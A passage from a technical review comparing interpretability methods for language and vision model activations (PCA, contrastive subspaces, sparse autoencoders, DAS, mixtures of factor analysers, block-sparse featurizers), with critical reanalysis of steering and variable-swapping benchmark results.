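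The contrastive subspace also worked better than the PCA subspace as a filter. Projecting a difference between averages onto the PCA subspace raised its AxBench score by 0.05 on Gemma and 0.08 on Qwen, while projecting it onto the contrastive subspace raised the score by between 0.28 and 0.36. However, CCS also learns from examples of many other concepts, which the PCA baseline doesn't use, so some of its advantage comes from extra labelled data. Tuning explains less of the advantage, because CCS still beat all the other steering methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and test when k and r were the same for every concept.

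PCA did much worse in long conversations. The researchers steered Qwen3-8B through 30 conversations of 20 turns each, using five AxBench concepts. With PCA, every reply counted as fluent, but only 9% expressed the concept in the first three turns and 4% in the last three. The difference between averages produced the concept in about half of the replies throughout, but the share of fluent replies fell from 65% to 13%. With CCS, 93% of replies were both fluent and expressed the concept at the start, and 80% did at the end. PCA's low figures seem inconsistent with its respectable AxBench score on the same model, so five concepts may be too few for a reliable estimate.

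One can also list the words whose probability a steering vector would raise most if it acted directly on the model's output. For "surprise" in Gemma, the top words were "disappeared", "murdered" and "washable" for PCA; "wow", "trembling" and "prelude" for the difference between averages; and "suddenly", "shocking" and "unexpectedly" for CCS. Yet PCA scored only 1.4 points below the difference between averages on emotions in Gemma, so a vector with a puzzling list of words can still steer fairly well.

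A language model judge gave most of these scores. As a check, 23 people rated 296 AxBench answers, and their ratings produced the same ranking of the five methods tested, including PCA, as the judge's.

### Swapping one variable between inputs

Steering can succeed with a roughly suitable direction, even if the vector also carries other information. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter test. A method must find features that carry one particular variable, so that swapping them between two inputs changes that variable but not the others.

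One task consists of multiple-choice questions such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?", with the choices A (gray), B (black), C (white) and D (brown). Mueller and colleagues suppose that the model first works out the position of the right choice, here the fourth, and then looks up its letter. To test whether a set of features encodes this position, they run the model on another question, whose right answer is in second place and whose choices have different letters. They then copy the features from that run into the run on the box question. The model should answer "B", the second letter in the box question, if the features carry only the position, and the letter from the other question if they carry the letter.

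The score is the percentage of such swaps that give the predicted answer. Mueller and colleagues compared five kinds of features:

- In DAS (distributed alignment search), they learn the directions themselves from labelled pairs of inputs.
- For neurons, principal components and SAE features, they train a mask on labelled pairs to select which features to swap.
- As a simple control, they swap the whole activation.

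PCA and SAEs therefore also get supervision, but only for choosing among directions they found without labels. Reconstruction quality has little effect on this test, because PCA can keep all its components and the researchers add the SAE's reconstruction error back to the edited activation. The result depends mainly on whether the directions separate the variables.

The table gives results for Gemma 2 2B on the multiple-choice questions about colours, school-level science questions in the same format, and the RAVEL task, where the aim is to change the country the model associates with a city without changing the continent or language. Each cell gives the average over layers, followed by the best layer's result in brackets.

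| Features | Colours: letter | Colours: position | Science: letter | Science: position | City: country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 95 (97) | 77 (93) | 88 (94) | 76 (88) | 57 (67) |
| Neurons | 84 (99) | 63 (84) | 82 (99) | 63 (80) | 53 (65) |
| PCA | 57 (96) | 52 (81) | 78 (98) | 64 (81) | 47 (53) |
| SAE | 73 (90) | 51 (65) | 70 (89) | 54 (70) | 49 (56) |
| Whole activation | 61 (100) | 44 (77) | 63 (100) | 43 (74) | 49 (57) |

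Mueller and colleagues conclude that neither PCA nor SAE features generally improve on neurons. On tasks scored by accuracy, their full results include PCA for 18 combinations of model and variable. Neurons had a higher average than PCA in 16 of these, and DAS did in 17. The exception for DAS was the "carry the one" step of two-digit addition in Gemma, where every method performed at about chance level.

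On the city task, PCA averaged higher than swapping everything, by 9 to 15 points for the continent and 5 to 6 points for the language. For the country, the two methods were about equal (47 against 49 in Gemma and 48 against 47 in Llama). A component that separates Paris from Tokyo probably reflects country, continent and language at once, so copying it to change the country may also change the other two.

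### Why the multiple-choice results seem to conflict

Mueller and colleagues write that PCA performs very poorly on the colour questions, while Barez and colleagues cite the benchmark as evidence that PCA can outperform SAEs in some settings. Both statements fit the data, because the ranking of the methods depends on the variable and on how one combines the layers.

For the answer's letter, PCA averaged far lower than SAEs across layers, at 57 against 73 in Gemma and 65 against 80 in Llama 3.1 8B. For the answer's position, PCA's best layer was clearly ahead of SAEs, at 81 against 65 in Gemma and 74 against 65 in Llama. Which method looks better therefore depends on whether one quotes the letter averages or the best-layer position scores.

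Averaging scores across layers and taking the best layer's score both have weaknesses. An average includes layers where the model may not yet have computed the variable or may no longer keep it in the same place. The best layer's score is almost useless for the letter, because swapping the whole activation at the last layer, just before the model answers, is bound to transfer the answer, and this control scored 100 in both models. The best layer's score is more informative for the position, where SAEs did worse than swapping the whole activation (65 against 77 in Gemma and 65 against 68 in Llama). But the test set contains only 50 questions, and picking the best of many layers favours lucky results.

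Mueller and colleagues suspect that PCA did badly on average because the training set has only about 100 colour questions. This is plausible because activations in these models have up to several thousand entries, so PCA on such a small sample finds far fewer directions than the space has dimensions. Whatever lies outside those directions can't be swapped in a meaningful way.

Having too few directions should lower PCA's scores most for a variable that takes up many dimensions. Mueller and colleagues gave DAS half the dimensions for the letter and only 16 for the position. As expected, PCA's average was 21 to 27 points below that of neurons for the letter in the three models tested, but only 6 to 13 points below for the position. On the science questions, which had thousands of training examples, PCA and neurons were never more than 4 points apart. PCA also beat SAEs there for both variables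 in both models, on both average and best-layer scores.

The shortage of data doesn't explain everything. The city task has about 30,000 training examples, but SAEs still averaged 1 to 3 points higher than PCA for all three variables in both models. This also contradicts Mueller and colleagues' summary, in which SAE features do worse than everything except the whole activation, with the colour questions as the only notable exception.

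Across the 16 combinations that include both methods, SAEs had the higher average in 10, PCA in 5, and they tied in 1. For the best layers, PCA was ahead in 9, SAEs in 4, and they tied in 3. Neither method is clearly better on this benchmark. A study that reports only an advantage over PCA could miss that the new features are still worse than neurons, which need no extraction.

### Supervision and its risks

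DAS performs best in most comparisons, which is expected because it learns its directions from the same kind of labelled pairs used in the test. It needs a hypothesis about which variable to look for, so it can't replace PCA or SAEs when researchers don't yet know what a network represents. Barez and colleagues likewise recommend supervised methods for concepts known in advance and SAEs for exploration.

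More flexible training can raise the scores further. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes two extensions of DAS that use non-linear functions during training. On the city task in Llama 3.1 8B, the simpler extension averaged 84 for continent, 70 for country and 72 for language, compared with 75, 58 and 63 for DAS and 62, 48 and 53 for PCA. The gains on the colour questions were small, and on two-digit addition the simpler extension did no better than DAS.

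But a flexible method may learn to compute the variable instead of finding it in the model. Arad and colleagues warn that highly expressive non-linear methods can locate almost any feature, including ones the model doesn't have, and call for more controls. This risk is smaller with PCA because the components don't depend on the labels, and training only decides which ones to swap. A high score with principal components would therefore be stronger evidence that the model represents the variable along those directions, but such scores have so far been less common than with DAS.

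## Do many local subspaces solve the problem?

Several small flat pieces can follow a curve more closely than a single flat space can. The ellipse from earlier extends 2 units from its centre horizontally and 1 unit vertically. The activations along its top, from (−1, 0.87) to (1, 0.87), have a mean of (0, 0.95) and vary mostly horizontally. One-component PCA fitted only to these activations rebuilds (0, 1) as (0, 0.95), about 0.05 from the ellipse. The global component rebuilt it as (0, 0), which is 1 away.

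Each piece is still flat and unbounded, though. Moving 2 units along the local component from (0, 0.95) leads to (2, 0.95), about 0.52 from the ellipse. Researchers also have to work out which activations belong to which piece, because most networks have nothing like the mapping network that Local Basis relies on.

### Grouping activations by subspace

Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2022), in *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)*, proposed that a concept is a subspace with several dimensions instead of a single direction. A basketball player's shirt can have many colours, and a subspace can hold all of them. Their method takes the activations at individual positions in an image classifier's feature map and proceeds in three steps:

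- It writes each activation as a combination of as few other activations as possible, and discards outliers.
- It treats two activations as similar if one has a large coefficient in the other's combination, then divides the resulting network of links into clusters.
- It runs PCA on each cluster and keeps as many components as a standard estimate of the cluster's dimension suggests. These components span the concept.

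The first step works because the simplest way to build an activation is usually to combine others from the same subspace. Suppose (1, 0) and (3, 0) lie on one line through the origin, and (0, 1) and (0, 4) lie on another. Multiplying (1, 0) by three gives (3, 0), and adding points from the other line doesn't help, so the method links the points on each line. In contrast, k-means with two clusters has its lowest error when it puts (0, 4) in one cluster and the other three points in the other.

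As with contrasting pairs, subtracting the mean before the PCA in the last step can remove what the activations in a cluster have in common.

Vielhaben and colleagues find a concept in a new image by measuring the angle between the concept's subspace and the activation at each position. They compared five concepts with five PCA directions in the classifier VGG16. For basketball, their concepts picked out shirts, heads, the ball, and the floor or wall, while no PCA direction picked out the ball. PCA did better on golden retrievers, which look more alike, but it used two directions for the nose. The comparison was made by eye, and five subspaces contain more directions than five components.

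### Completeness

The same researchers developed the method further in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023), which adds a way to divide a prediction among the concepts. It uses the last hidden layer, where the rest of the network is linear. Let C₁ to Cₘ be the concept subspaces, and let C⊥ contain everything perpendicular to all of them. The method splits an activation into one part from each:

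a = a₁ + … + aₘ + a⊥

If w is the weight vector for a class and b the constant term, the class score is then

w · a + b = w · a₁ + … + w · aₘ + w · a⊥ + b

The contributions of the concepts, the remainder and the constant add up exactly to the score, which is called the completeness property. For example, suppose one concept lies along (1, 0) and another along (1, 1), and w = (2, 1). The activation a = (3, 1) is 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1), so the concepts contribute 4 and 3, which add up to w · a = 7.

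PCA is also complete if one includes the mean and the components left out, so completeness alone isn't an argument for local subspaces. The split also has to be unique. Vielhaben and colleagues assume that no two concept subspaces overlap, but this doesn't guarantee uniqueness. The three concepts at 120 degrees lie on different lines but add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all three coefficients doesn't change the activation. In the main experiments, the subspaces were probably independent because they had about 200 dimensions in total in a layer with 2,048, but independence is a stronger condition than the one stated.

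A second quantity, the completeness score, measures how much of the weight vector the concepts cover:

η = 1 − |w⊥|²/|w|²

where w⊥ is the part of w perpendicular to all the concepts. A score of 0.5 means that half of the squared length of w lies within the concepts' combined span. It doesn't mean that the concepts account for half of each prediction, which also depends on the activations.

### Fewer concepts but more dimensions

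The table shows how many concepts each method needed to reach a completeness score of 0.5 in a ResNet-50, averaged over ten ImageNet classes. The last column is the product of the two averages, so it is approximate.

| Method | Concepts | Dimensions per concept | Total dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse subspace clustering, then PCA | 4.8 | 44.2 | 212 |
| k-means, then PCA | 2.7 | 74.7 | 202 |
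| PCA | 146.7 | 1 | 147 |

Vielhaben and colleagues emphasise that PCA needs 30 times as many concepts as the local method, but it needs fewer dimensions in total, so it covers the weight vector more efficiently. Each local concept contains about 44 directions, and a person still has to find a name that fits all of them. The axes within a concept also have the same ambiguities as ordinary principal components.

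A second experiment tested whether the concepts matter for predictions. The researchers assigned each position in an image to the concept with the largest part there, then painted over the regions for one concept at a time, starting with the most relevant. With subspace clustering, accuracy fell steeply as they covered more concepts. With PCA, it fell after the first concept and then levelled off, because the first concept covered most of the object. The same happened when they forced the clustered subspaces to be perpendicular.

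They conclude that perpendicular concepts are a poor fit for related features, such as a dog's head and its fur. The shared average of the activations may also contribute. In a layer without negative values, every activation has a large component along this average. Several overlapping subspaces can contain the average, but only one can contain it completely if the subspaces are perpendicular. That subspace is then likely to hold the largest part of the activation at most positions. Repeating the test on centred activations would show how much of the difference remains.

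The number of dimensions needed also depends on how the network was trained. Five concepts reached a score of 0.89 in a ResNet-50 with its original weights but only 0.49 in one trained with a newer procedure.

### Mixtures of factor analysers

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, brought local subspaces to language models. They used a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), a statistical model from the 1990s that learns the regions and their subspaces together. It assumes that each activation arises in two stages. First, one of m regions is chosen at random, with region j having probability πⱼ. The activation is then

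a = μⱼ + Wⱼz + ε

Here μⱼ is the centre of the region, or centroid. The columns of Wⱼ, called loadings, span its local subspace, and z contains the coordinates within it, which follow a standard Gaussian distribution. The noise ε is independent for each neuron. Its variances form a diagonal matrix Ψ, which all regions share. Each region is therefore a Gaussian cloud with covariance

Cⱼ = WⱼWⱼᵀ + Ψ

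To find the region for a new activation, one uses Bayes' theorem:

p(j | a) = πⱼN(a; μⱼ, Cⱼ) / [π₁N(a; μ₁, C₁) + … + πₘN(a; μₘ, Cₘ)]

where N is the Gaussian density. This takes account of a region's shape as well as its distance. Suppose two equally common regions have centres at (0, 0) and (5, 0). The first has a variance of 9 horizontally and 1 vertically, and the second has a variance of 1 in both directions. The activation (3, 0) is nearer to the second centre, but it belongs to the first region with a probability of about 60%. k-means would assign it to the second.

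The estimated coordinates within the chosen region are

ẑ = (I + WⱼᵀΨ⁻¹Wⱼ)⁻¹WⱼᵀΨ⁻¹(a − μⱼ)

and the reconstruction is approximately μⱼ + Wⱼẑ, a centroid plus a local offset. (The full formula averages over the regions by probability.) Unlike PCA, factor analysis attributes some of the offset to noise. If Wⱼ is the single column (2, 0), every noise variance is 1 and the activation is (3, 1) from the centre, then ẑ is 1.2 and the local offset is (2.4, 0), whereas PCA along the same axis would keep (3, 0).

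The individual loadings are arbitrary because rotating the columns of Wⱼ leaves the covariance unchanged. Shafran and colleagues therefore interpret each local subspace as a whole.

### Training and what the regions contain

They trained twelve mixtures on the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. They used two layers of each model, about one third and two thirds of the way through, and trained three mixtures per layer, with roughly 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions. Every region had ten local dimensions. They initialized the centroids with k-means on 4 million activations, then adjusted all the parameters by gradient descent to maximize the likelihood of 100 million activations.

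Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National", and others covered a broad theme, such as film genres. Most of Llama's regions were broad even when there were 32,000, while Gemma's became narrower as the number of regions grew. The local directions often separated subtopics. In a region about superheroes, moving towards the centroid made words such as "Superman" and "Batman" more likely. One loading favoured words about Superman, and another favoured film directors and the Warner studio.

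A theme could also span several regions. Shafran and colleagues took 670 regions from the mixtures that had 8,000 and asked a language model to compare each one with its three nearest neighbours. At least one neighbour had the same theme in 61% of cases, and all three did in 20%.

They also judged how much of each reconstruction people could interpret. For 50 activations per method, they added up the lengths of the interpretable parts and divided by the total length of all the parts. The average was 0.96 for the mixture and 0.29 for SAEs. But the mixture has only two parts, a centroid and an offset, and the centroid can be much longer. If the centroid has length 10 and the offset has length 2, the score is 0.83 when only the centroid is interpretable. k-means would get a perfect score whenever its centroid was interpretable, so this result doesn't show that the local subspaces are easier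 to understand than principal components.

The subspaces make the reconstructions more accurate, since k-means with the same number of regions had 1.3 to 1.5 times the squared error. Shafran and colleagues write that SAEs reconstructed better than the mixtures in all settings, but their figures show exceptions. In layer 8 of Llama, the SAE's error was 0.023 and the mixtures' errors were 0.004 to 0.005. The largest mixture slightly beat the SAE in layer 18 of Gemma. Shafran and colleagues didn't include PCA in the comparison. A mixture can fail on activations unlike its training data, because it has to use an existing region even when none fits.

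### Localising variables

PCA does appear in their test on MIB, a benchmark in which researchers swap selected features between inputs to change one variable. For this test, they trained much smaller mixtures at every layer on the benchmark's training data. They assigned each activation to its most likely region and trained a mask that determines whether to swap the region's identity and which local coordinates to swap. The table gives the best layer's accuracy. The first three tasks concern facts about cities, and the fourth concerns the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. DAS learns its directions from labelled pairs.

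| Model | Task | PCA | SAE | MFA | Neurons | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| | Position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
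| | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| | Position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixture beat PCA by 7 to 16 points on the city tasks. On the position task, it was 2 points ahead in Gemma and 4 points behind in Llama.

Even the mixture's small lead in Gemma is doubtful, because Mueller and colleagues report 81 for PCA's best layer on this task, which would tie it with the mixture. Averaging the published scores over all layers also reverses the order in both models, with PCA ahead by 54 to 51 in Gemma and the mixture ahead by 60 to 53 in Llama. The position task therefore has no clear winner.

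### Is locality responsible for the gains?

The gains on the city tasks don't seem to come from having many regions. Shafran and colleagues also fitted a single factor analyser, a global method with one centre and one subspace for all the activations, and it matched the mixture on these tasks. The number of vectors can't explain the gains either, because the single analyser had only 10 or 20 loadings, while PCA could keep far more components.

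The advantage over PCA must therefore come from something else. It may come from the separate noise term for each neuron, which keeps variation specific to one neuron out of the shared directions. It may also arise because a small subspace leaves more of the original activation unchanged when researchers swap features. Running PCA with 10 or 20 components would help distinguish these explanations.

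On the position task, the single analyser scored 35% in both models, compared with 80% and 71% for the mixtures. Shafran and colleagues take this as evidence that locality matters in more complex settings. But the single analyser had at most 50 loadings, while the mixtures had 100 to 250 regions with 25 to 50 loadings each, for a total of 2,600 to 12,750 vectors including the centroids. PCA, which is also global but can have many more components than the single analyser, did about as well as the mixtures. The single analyser could therefore have failed because it had too few directions.

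The imbalance is even greater for the large mixtures. A mixture with 8,000 regions has one centroid and ten loadings per region, or about 88,000 vectors. PCA can return at most 2,304 in Gemma 2 2B and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. An advantage over PCA could come from locality or from having more vectors. More vectors aren't enough, since SAEs also have large dictionaries and did worse than both PCA and the mixtures on the position task. A better control would match the number of vectors and the number used for each activation, and vary only whether the directions are global or local.

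In an ablation on Gemma, the mask could use only the mixture's centroids. Accuracy on the city tasks hardly changed (86% for continent, 64% for language and 59% for country), so knowing the region is enough for these facts. On the position task, accuracy fell from 80% to 39%. The full mixture scored between 36% and 47% in Gemma's first 17 layers, where the position variable is hard to find, so the centroids alone seem to carry almost no useful information about position, and the local coordinates are essential.

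### Steering towards a centroid

To steer with a mixture, Shafran and colleagues move the activation part of the way to a centroid:

a′ = (1 − α)a + αμⱼ

With α = 0.3, for example, the result is 70% of the original activation plus 30% of the centroid. Ordinary steering, by contrast, adds the same vector whatever the original activation. In a preliminary test on Gemma, adding the centroid instead of moving towards it reduced the average score from 0.24 to 0.12.

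In the main test, the researchers steered continuations of "I think that" with 250 randomly chosen centroids or SAE directions from each layer. A language model rated how well the text expressed the concept and how fluent it was. The mixtures' median score was roughly twice that of SAEs in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, although the mixtures did poorly in Llama's layer 8. They also beat the difference between averages in most settings, but prompting and a supervised method called ReFT-r1 beat the mixtures. The mixtures' lead came from expressing the concept more strongly, and their text was slightly less fluent on average.

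These results are encouraging for clustering, but they provide little evidence about local subspaces because the edits use only the centroids. The test did not include PCA or plain k-means centres, which would have been the natural baseline. Using more regions did not consistently improve the results. Each method also had to express its own concepts, and a broad theme such as films may be easier to work into a sentence than the narrow pattern that an SAE direction represents.

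### When an activation belongs to several regions

A mixture assumes that each activation comes from one region. This may be the wrong model if a network represents several concepts at once. Bhalla and colleagues describe an alternative, the additive mixture of manifolds:

a = m₁ + m₂ + … + mₛ

Each term is a point on a different low-dimensional manifold, and only a few of the many manifolds contribute to any one activation. For example, one term might lie on the ring of weekdays and another on the surface of colours. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, this model reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. It resembles the sums of convex regions proposed for DINOv2, except that the manifolds can be curved and hollow. Bhalla and colleagues offer it as a working model and don't claim that networks satisfy it.

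Under this model, covering the data can take far more regions than there are pieces to learn. Suppose an activation is the sum of points on five rings, and seven flat pieces are enough to follow each ring. There are only 35 pieces to learn, but covering every combination could take 7⁵ = 16,807 regions. Local subspaces can reduce this number, because a region for Wednesday, for example, could represent colour in its local coordinates. But the regions for the other six days would each need their own copy of the colour directions, and the model would not indicate that these copies represent the same thing.

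PCA doesn't have this problem of combinations. If the rings lie in separate planes, it needs only ten dimensions for all of them. But PCA doesn't separate one ring from another or keep reconstructions on the rings.

The localisation results fit the additive model reasonably well. DAS, which learns one global subspace for each variable, beat the mixture on six of the eight tasks. This suggests that a variable can occupy much the same subspace throughout the data. But DAS also has the advantage of supervision, so the comparison isn't enough to decide between the two models.

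### Can a sparse autoencoder represent a manifold?

An SAE adds vectors together, so it can represent several concepts at once. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two ways it can represent a curved concept. In capture, a small fixed group of dictionary vectors spans the whole manifold, and their coefficients change smoothly along it. In tiling, different vectors respond to different stretches of the manifold, such as one for Monday and Tuesday and another for the weekend.

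They prove that an idealised sparse method will capture a manifold in a k-dimensional subspace if its reconstructions are accurate enough, k dictionary vectors span that subspace, and no two dictionary vectors have a cosine similarity of 1/(2k − 1) or more. For a ring in a plane, k is 2 and the limit is one third. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a dictionary or that an ordinary encoder will choose the right vectors.

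In an artificial test with known manifolds, how well the SAE captured them depended on how many coefficients it could use. With too few, it split the manifolds across unrelated groups of vectors. With about four, small groups of vectors captured them. With too many, redundant vectors became active together and lost their specific meaning, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. In language models, they found a mixture of capture and tiling, so individual SAE directions often represented the concept poorly.

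This may explain part of the instability of SAEs, since different training runs can tile the same ring differently and reconstruct it equally well. It may also explain why steering with a single direction often works badly, because a vector that matches one part of a ring leads off it elsewhere. Bhalla and colleagues could recover some of the manifolds afterwards by grouping vectors that were active together more or less often than chance would predict.

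### Block-sparse featurizers

If concepts are sums of manifolds, a more direct solution is to learn the groups from the start. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, divide the dictionary into blocks of b vectors, each block meant for one concept. The code must use few blocks, but all the coefficients within an active block can be non-zero.

The block method differs from an ordinary SAE in which coefficients it keeps. Suppose two blocks have the coefficients (3, 4) and (0, 4.5). Keeping the largest single coefficient would select 4.5. The block method compares lengths, which are 5 and 4.5, so it keeps (3, 4). Rotating the axes inside a block doesn't change its length, so the selection doesn't depend on which axes are used. The coefficients can also be negative. If they couldn't, a block with two perpendicular vectors could cover only a quarter of a ring around the origin.

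Fel and colleagues derive this approach from the additive model. They assume that each manifold lies in a known b-dimensional subspace, that concepts switch on independently with probability π, that an active code is equally likely to be anywhere in a ball, and that the noise has variance σ². The most probable code then minimises

½‖a − â‖² + λ × (number of active blocks)

where λ = σ² log[(1 − π)V/π] and V is the volume of the ball. Switching on a block therefore costs more when concepts are rare, and moving around within a block costs nothing. Finding the exact minimum is generally impractical, so they propose three approximations:

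- The vanilla version learns separate encoder and decoder matrices and keeps the k longest blocks.
- The Grassmannian version also keeps the k longest blocks, but makes the vectors in each block perpendicular and uses the same matrix to encode and decode, up to a scale factor.
- The group lasso version shrinks the length of every block and sets the shortest ones to zero.

The Grassmannian version is closely related to PCA. With a single block that is always active, its best solution spans the same subspace as uncentred PCA with b components. Adding blocks gives several such subspaces, and each activation can use more than one.

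In an artificial test, Fel and colleagues added together points from known lines, circles, spheres and other shapes, then checked how well a single block could recover each shape's contribution. The three versions explained 93% to 97% of the variance, compared with 53% for a TopK SAE and 99% for an ideal method. The published form of the mixture of factor analysers broke the shapes up or collapsed them. This is to be expected, because the data followed the additive model exactly and violated the mixture's assumption of one region per activation. The test shows that the choice of model matters, but it doesn't establish which model describes a real network.

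Some evidence comes from real networks too. On the image model DINOv3, all three versions needed fewer bits than SAEs to describe the activations, and the concepts typically had two to four dimensions. In the older classifier InceptionV1, neurons known for detecting curves at different angles read from one continuous manifold of curves. Two to four dimensions are much easier to inspect than the 44 per concept from subspace clustering, though the two figures come from different networks and different ways of estimating dimension.
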